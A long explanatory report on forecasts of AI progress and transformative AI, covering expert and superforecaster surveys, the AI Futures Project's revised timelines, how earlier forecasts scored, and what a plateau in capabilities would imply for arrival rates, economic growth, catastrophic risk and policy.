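Forecasts of AI's impact have also changed slowly. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The longest measured 80% horizon grew about sevenfold over the same months. Impact depends on adoption as well as ability,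 so a small change in the ratings may be reasonable. In the later survey, experts gave a 70% chance of level 8 or above, which leaves a 30% chance that AI will be no more important than a "technology of the decade". That outcome would fit either a plateau or very slow adoption of much better AI.

The panel has not published a newer date for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, which was about catastrophes and other harms. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, from June and July, which was about what would happen to health and wealth at each speed of progress. The panel's AGI dates therefore predate the mathematical results and the faster benchmark growth of the second half of 2026.

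### What AI researchers said earlier

AI Impacts has run larger surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers in 2023. They gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the date given in a similar survey a year before.

The survey's forecast date was 2047 for machines that could do every task, but 2116 for when all occupations could be fully automated. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years, five times as much as a year of new evidence did. Readers can therefore cite the same survey to support either a plateau or rapid progress.

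A newer edition, from December 2024, covers more than 1,000 researchers. Todd (2026) highlights one of its forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026, about 28 years earlier. Such a large error, revealed in under two years, is a reason to distrust the researchers' other distant dates, although checkable answers have helped AI more in mathematics than in any other field.

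### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project's forecasts are at the early end of the range, and it revises them every few months. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI automating its own development in 2027, the single year they considered most likely. Their median dates were later because they thought a long delay was more plausible than an arrival much before 2027.

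At the end of 2025, the group moved its forecast dates later. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that his new estimate was "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group's model forecast superintelligence in 2034.

The group's forecasts moved earlier again within months. Its main milestone at the time was an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's horizons, and Kokotajlo had lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated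 coder would need, from three years to one.

By August the group was also using two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one on AI companies' revenue. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives these dates for the automated coder.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
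| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland gave a 10% chance that coding would still need people in late 2070. Halstead's model gave a nearly 90% chance of an automated coder by January 2035, but he lowered this to 80% to allow for factors it might omit. Two of the three forecasters best known for expecting fast progress therefore saw a real chance that programming would not be fully automated by the end of the 2030s.

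Since August, the group's forecasts have also been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, so a plateau caused by a treaty or a long voluntary pause would not be evidence against them.

### The revisions of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) shortened their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now discuss a stronger milestone, an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff even if that staff were the best in the world. All of them think it will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

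They interpret METR's findings to mean that AI's help has made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched this speed-up, the median date for the automated researcher became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

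Under the old model, the speed-up had a 4% chance, so someone who fully trusted that model would need METR's report to be at least 24 times as likely with the speed-up as without it to reach even odds that the speed-up was real. The report is not obviously that strong, because METR called AI's share of the acceleration a guess and Anthropic removed much of the evidence. However, the group had never fully trusted its model, and weaker evidence would be enough for a forecaster who trusted it less. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would change the overall conclusion.

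But in the same month, OpenAI's own figures on a measure similar to METR's showed only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the news site Defense One. Zvi also expects fast progress but doesn't go as far. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of the automated researcher arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the revisions were in the right direction but months late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing how much faster they were working.

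### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be compared with results. Most of the figures below come from Todd, a member of the LEAP panel who scored his own predictions as well as other people's.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Longest horizon at 80% success | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
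| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | "AI 2027": $38 billion | About $65 billion |

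Todd expected more progress on both tests than most of the panel did, but his forecasts were still far too low. Only 23% of LEAP's experts predicted that AI would nearly complete FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he forecast growth halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated low scores as a sign of slow progress. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, like a rise from 10% to 20%, but it looks negligible on a chart.

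The experts' forecast in the first row of the table may not look wrong in the end, because METR's tasks have been too short to measure the best models since May. If METR reports no higher result before January, the forecast will look almost exactly right, but only because of this measurement limit. Todd predicted 6 hours and thought in October that this was on track.

Some forecasts were too high. Todd now thinks his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high as well. He believes company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. But some leaders were further off than that. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. Nearly a year after that date, only about a sixth of AI's work on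 the Remote Labor Index was acceptable.

"AI 2027" has done well for such a detailed scenario. In August its authors estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also listed misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and public interest in AI had barely grown, according to the poll they had chosen. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

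Forecasters can also misjudge how much AI performance depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes one such error. Its author had expected AI's time horizon to be about four times as long on easy-to-check software work as on METR's tasks, but it now seems to be about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100. The horizon is shorter on randomly chosen jobs inside AI companies than on METR's tasks, so applying the corrected figure to ordinary jobs would greatly overestimate what AI can do there.

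This record is evidence against forecasts that AI's measured abilities were about to level off. It is weaker evidence about the 2030s, because every scored forecast covers less than two years, during a period when spending on AI grew very fast. A forecaster who assumed the recent trend would continue would have done well throughout, but that assumption would fail to predict the start of any plateau.

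### Who answers, and whom they listen to

People who think AI will matter a great deal are more likely to make a career of studying it, and more than a third of LEAP's experts work on AI policy. The panel therefore probably expects more progress than a random sample of equally informed people would. Surveys of conference authors may instead underrepresent employees of the leading companies, who see unreleased models but may publish less than academics do. These biases could push the two kinds of survey in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either bias is.

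Wording can matter even more than selection. In an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public's median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the odds of a lightning strike. AGI dates are probably less sensitive to wording than estimates of tiny probabilities, but the gap between 2047 and 2116 shows that wording can still change them greatly.

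Large numbers of forecasters do not help much if they make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation ρ. The average of n forecasts is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, LEAP's 339 experts would be worth about three independent forecasters. Experts who all read the same METR chart could easily have errors that closely related.

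The full-time forecasters rely on each other's views more openly. In August, Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time for AI's help to programmers than he would have chosen alone, partly because he respected the judgement of Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. In April, the group had counted the confidence of AI company researchers as a small piece of evidence. Mother Jones describes the people who issued the most alarming warnings in November as a small world, and two of them, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, are married to each other.

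It is sensible for each forecaster to defer to well-informed colleagues, but their agreement is then weaker evidence than it appears. Several of the AI Futures Project's extrapolations in November also used data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent acceleration is a one-time gain, most of the projected dates will be too early.

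## What a plateau would do to forecasts of transformative AI

Readers need a forecast broken down by year, not just a median date, to know what the forecaster would believe if transformative AI had not arrived by that date. The arrival rate for a year is the probability that transformative AI arrives that year if it has not arrived before. A plateau would lower this rate, and the size of the drop would determine most of what a forecaster should expect from the 2030s.

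### Why the rate depends on growing inputs

If the arrival rate in year *i* is hᵢ, the chance of arrival within *n* years is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ)

The simplest choice is to assume the same rate every year, as an insurer might for floods. That suits a process whose causes stay the same, but AI developers increase their inputs several-fold each year and cannot do so for much longer.

Suppose a forecaster thinks transformative AI requires an unknown amount of effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of training methods), and that this amount is equally likely to fall within any of the next ten orders of magnitude. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows twelvefold. At that pace, developers cross about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. If growth in effective compute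 slowed to twofold a year, they would cross only 0.3, and the chance of reaching the required amount in any given year would fall by almost three quarters.

The next table uses invented rates. Both columns assume 15% a year from 2027 to 2030. After that, the rate drops to 3% in the first column and stays at 15% in the second.

| Chance of arrival | 3% a year after 2030 | 15% a year throughout |
|---|---|---|
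| By the end of 2030 | 48% | 48% |
| By the end of 2040 | 62% | 90% |
| From 2031 to 2040, if nothing has arrived by the end of 2030 | 26% | 80% |

Because the rate falls, a forecaster's median date can suddenly become decades later. In 2026, a forecaster who accepted the first column would give a median of 2032. If 2030 ended without transformative AI, the same forecaster's median would jump to 2053. The forecaster would have applied the same rates all along, but critics would probably accuse them of moving the goalposts.

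### "By 2030 or much later"

Benjamin Todd makes this kind of argument about AGI in the 80,000 Hours article, first published in March 2025 and updated in October 2026. Growth in compute is likely to slow after about 2028, and growth in research staff cannot last much longer either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and two more tenfold increases would bring it to 300,000. Todd estimates that two years' worth of progress could take three to five years if growth in compute slows, and five to seven if growth in staff also slows sharply. He argues that progress will slow unless AI becomes good enough in time to pay for its own chips and do much of its own research, and he expects this to be settled between 2028 and 2032.

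Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an earlier version of the argument in 2024. Rose-Hulman's lecture slides, *Situational Awareness Chpt 1* (2024), include his heading for it, "It's this decade or bust".

Todd's odds are less stark than that heading. Assuming no major pause, he gives 40% to a fast scenario in the next few years, 30% to a medium one before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a long wait. If the fast scenario runs to the end of 2029, these odds imply an arrival rate of about 16% a year until then and 11% a year from 2030 to 2035. If it runs to the end of 2030, the rates are 12% before and 13% after, so the rate does not fall. Todd warns that his odds can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so the exact rates are unreliable. But they suggest that a forecaster who accepts his reasoning should expect the big drop in the arrival rate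 in the mid-2030s rather than at the start of 2031.

One reason is that developers may nearly reach their goal before growth slows. If AI in 2029 were two years short of that goal at the old pace, it would still get there between 2034 and 2036 under Todd's slowest estimate.

New methods could also keep the rate up. Todd counts a new driver of progress every year or two, such as training models to reason, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, roughly every ten years. If fundamental advances arrived at random once a decade on average, there would be a 63% chance of at least one during the 2030s. Todd argues that researchers find new methods because their compute and numbers keep growing. That is a good reason to expect fewer discoveries after 2030, but an arrival rate near zero would be hard to defend.

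Existing models may also have delayed effects. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on society, and society could take years to reorganise around a model that developers finished in 2029. If that took five years, the 15% rates in the example would apply from 2032 to 2035 instead of 2027 to 2030. Transformation would then be most likely during the plateau in capabilities.

Finally, investment can return. Todd notes that TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, spent only $150 billion on equipment and factories in five years, and that AI companies with trillions of dollars in revenue could pay for far more. They could also pay two or three times the current price for electricity, which is a small part of the cost of running AI. If the invented 3% rate lasted only until 2035 and then rose to 10% as new factories opened, the chance of arrival between 2031 and 2040 would be 49% instead of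 26%. This objection depends on revenue continuing to grow while models improve slowly, but Todd expects revenue growth to slow if models stop improving.

### How far a stall should move a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that a plateau has begun, and the best scores then stay flat for two years. The forecaster thinks two flat years would be four-in-five likely under a plateau and one-in-ten likely otherwise. These numbers are invented too. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a plateau is now

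(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 67%

The absence of transformative AI is, by itself, much weaker evidence of a plateau. If the chance of arrival is 3% a year under a plateau and 15% a year otherwise, four years without an arrival would raise the probability of a plateau only from 20% to 30%.

If progress really did stall, most of the disagreement would be about the one-in-ten figure for the chance of a false alarm. There have been at least two false alarms in recent years. In 2024, shortly before reasoning models appeared, many observers thought progress was slowing because larger models had begun to disappoint. In 2025, agents disappointed. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called them "slop" in October and reversed his view within two months. By the time Wiblin published a video explaining why so many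 experts had moved their AGI dates later, opinion was already moving back toward earlier ones.

Progress can also falsely appear to have stopped when models score near the maximum on a benchmark. Models reached near-perfect scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier just over a year after its release, and from then on the scores would have stayed flat however much models improved at mathematics. METR's time horizons have a similar problem above 16 hours. Public scores can also stay flat because developers are holding back their best models, which becomes more likely as they delay releases for safety reasons.

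To show how much this matters, the table changes only the chance of seeing two flat years without a plateau and keeps the other invented numbers the same. The last column combines an arrival rate of 3% under a plateau with 15% otherwise.

| Evidence | Chance of two flat years without a plateau | Chance of a plateau afterwards | Chance of transformative AI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
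| No flat years yet | – | 20% | 70% |
| Worn-out tests, public models only | 40% | 33% | 62% |
| Mixed evidence | 10% | 67% | 44% |
| New, hard tests, including unreleased models | 2% | 91% | 31% |

Two flat years should therefore more than halve a forecast if the tests are good, but hardly change it if they are poor. Some causes of a stall would also justify a smaller change than the table gives. If governments had caused the stall by pausing training, for instance, the arrival rate would depend on how long the pause lasted, and 3% a year could be far too low for the years after it ended.

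### What economists expect from slow and rapid progress

A few surveys have asked people to suppose that AI progress is slow or rapid and then forecast what follows. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists such questions between October 2025 and February 2026. The scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. The economists' median forecasts for the United States follow.

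| Outcome | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual GDP growth, 2025 to 2029 | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Average annual GDP growth, 2045 to 2049 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work, start of 2030 | 61.5% | 59.3% |
| The same share, start of 2050 | 59.2% | 55.0% |

None of the four rows is a forecast for a plateau through the 2030s. The first and third, which news summaries tend to label "2030", end before the date that the scenarios describe, so they mostly cover the period leading up to it. The mid-century rows come at least 14 years after the scenarios end, and an economist who assumed slow progress up to 2030 could have imagined anything afterwards, including a breakthrough in 2035.

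Still, the gap at mid-century is large. Over twenty years, an economy growing at 2% a year grows by about half, while one growing at 3.5% doubles. The difference in the last row is about 11 million people at today's population, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million jobs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, notes that the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5% between 1992 and 2001. So the economists expected even very capable AI to produce growth at a rate the country has seen before. They were unsure, with a typical 80% range of 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress.

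AI specialists expect more growth. Those in the same study forecast 5.3% for the late 2040s under rapid progress. In June and July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about growth across all advanced economies. The median forecast for 2050 was 5%, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%.

According to Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), only 5.2% of the variance in the economists' forecasts came from disagreement about AI's capabilities. The rest came from disagreement about what capable AI would do to the economy. The calculation compares rapid progress, which the economists thought unlikely, with slow and moderate progress combined. The 5.2% figure is therefore weak evidence about how much a plateau would matter to their forecasts, because it barely reflects the difference between slow and moderate progress.

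A model from Anthropic's research institute produces a much wider range of outcomes. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) assume that AI automates a growing share of cognitive work between 2026 and 2030. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual GDP growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. These results follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts, but they show why the speed at which AI capabilities arrive matters so much, because almost all the economic upheaval occurs in scenarios that a plateau would rule out.

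### Catastrophic risk and lost benefits

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The scenarios again describe AI in 2030, and the chances are cumulative.

| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
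| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The slow-progress figure for 2100 in the table is still below the rapid-progress figure for 2050, so the forecasts imply that slow progress would do more than postpone the danger. The experts seem to think that a delay makes AI safer, and many of them wrote that fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Another possible explanation is that slow progress before 2030 would be a sign that dangerous AI is harder to build than people thought. In that case, a deliberate slowdown would reduce the risk by less than the table suggests, because it would not make the technology any harder to build.

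Smaller harms would remain even if AI progressed slowly. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly.

A plateau might also lead to deaths that better AI would have prevented. In the panel's later survey, the median expert forecast was 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under slow progress and 500,000 under rapid progress. The forecasts for American life expectancy in 2100 were 85 and 95 years, respectively. These differences are speculative, and several panellists doubted that new treatments would help much where poverty and weak health systems are the main problem. But a forecaster who counts the lower risk of catastrophe as a benefit of a plateau should also count these losses.

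### A plateau at the level of late 2026

If AI never improved beyond its level at the end of 2026, the economy would still change for years, because most organisations had barely begun to use the AI that existed by then. Todd estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue is about $100 billion a year, while white-collar workers earn about $25 trillion, roughly a quarter of the world's output. Even if that revenue grew tenfold, it would be only 4% of those wages.

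As a hypothetical example, if the AI of 2026 could save a fifth of the time spent on half of all work, full adoption would raise output per hour by about 11%. Spread over twenty years, that would add about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth, even if no new models were released. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the much shorter information-technology boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points a year. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* has a more cautious central case, in which AI spreads steadily and raises American productivity by about 3.5% over a decade. In an economy of around $30 trillion, that would still be worth about $1 trillion a year by the end of that period.

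In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel challenged a stronger version of this claim, that the AI systems of the time would transform the economy more than the internet did even if all progress stopped (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He argued that large companies were holding back because models could not learn on the job as people do, which made it hard to get ordinary human-like work out of them, and not because managers were stodgy. The models of late 2026 are far better than the ones he was describing, but they generally still lack this ability, so part of his objection stands. It is a reason to expect that many tasks models can do in tests will not be handed over to them in practice.

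Growth of half a percentage point a year would be a large economic change but not an industrial revolution, so a plateau at this level would probably postpone transformative AI even while AI changed many jobs.

The timing of productivity gains could also mislead forecasters. Some of the surveyed economists expected firms to spend heavily at first on retraining and new ways of working, spending that national statistics do not count as investment. Measured productivity would look poor for years and improve later. If AI stopped improving in 2027, the productivity boom might still arrive in 2035, and people would be tempted to credit it to better AI.

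### What more time would change

Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any catastrophe on the scale of those in the table above. The median expert gives a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the forecast gives a one in four chance that it comes by 2031 and a one in two chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying these gives roughly a 16% chance of a warning event of this size by 2031 and 31% by 2035. If transformative AI came in 2031, it would therefore most likely come without such a warning, and a delay to 2035 would only double the chance of one.

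Governments may act sooner than that. The median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030, and 75% by 2034. If a plateau delayed transformative AI by a few years, regulators would be more likely to have used such powers at least once before it arrived. However, these forecasts are not conditional on slow progress. In a plateau, governments would have fewer alarming models to restrict and might lose interest.

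Longer timelines also change which economic policies make sense. Karger and colleagues note that slow and uneven adoption favours targeted help for displaced workers, whereas rapid automation may require new systems of taxation and redistribution. One study they cite found that an American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by more than three months on average and raised total earnings by over $18,000 per person. Such programmes help workers one at a time, so they suit a plateau in which jobs disappear gradually. Almost 72% of the economists supported a retraining programme for AI, but they saw only a 10% chance that the government would introduce it.
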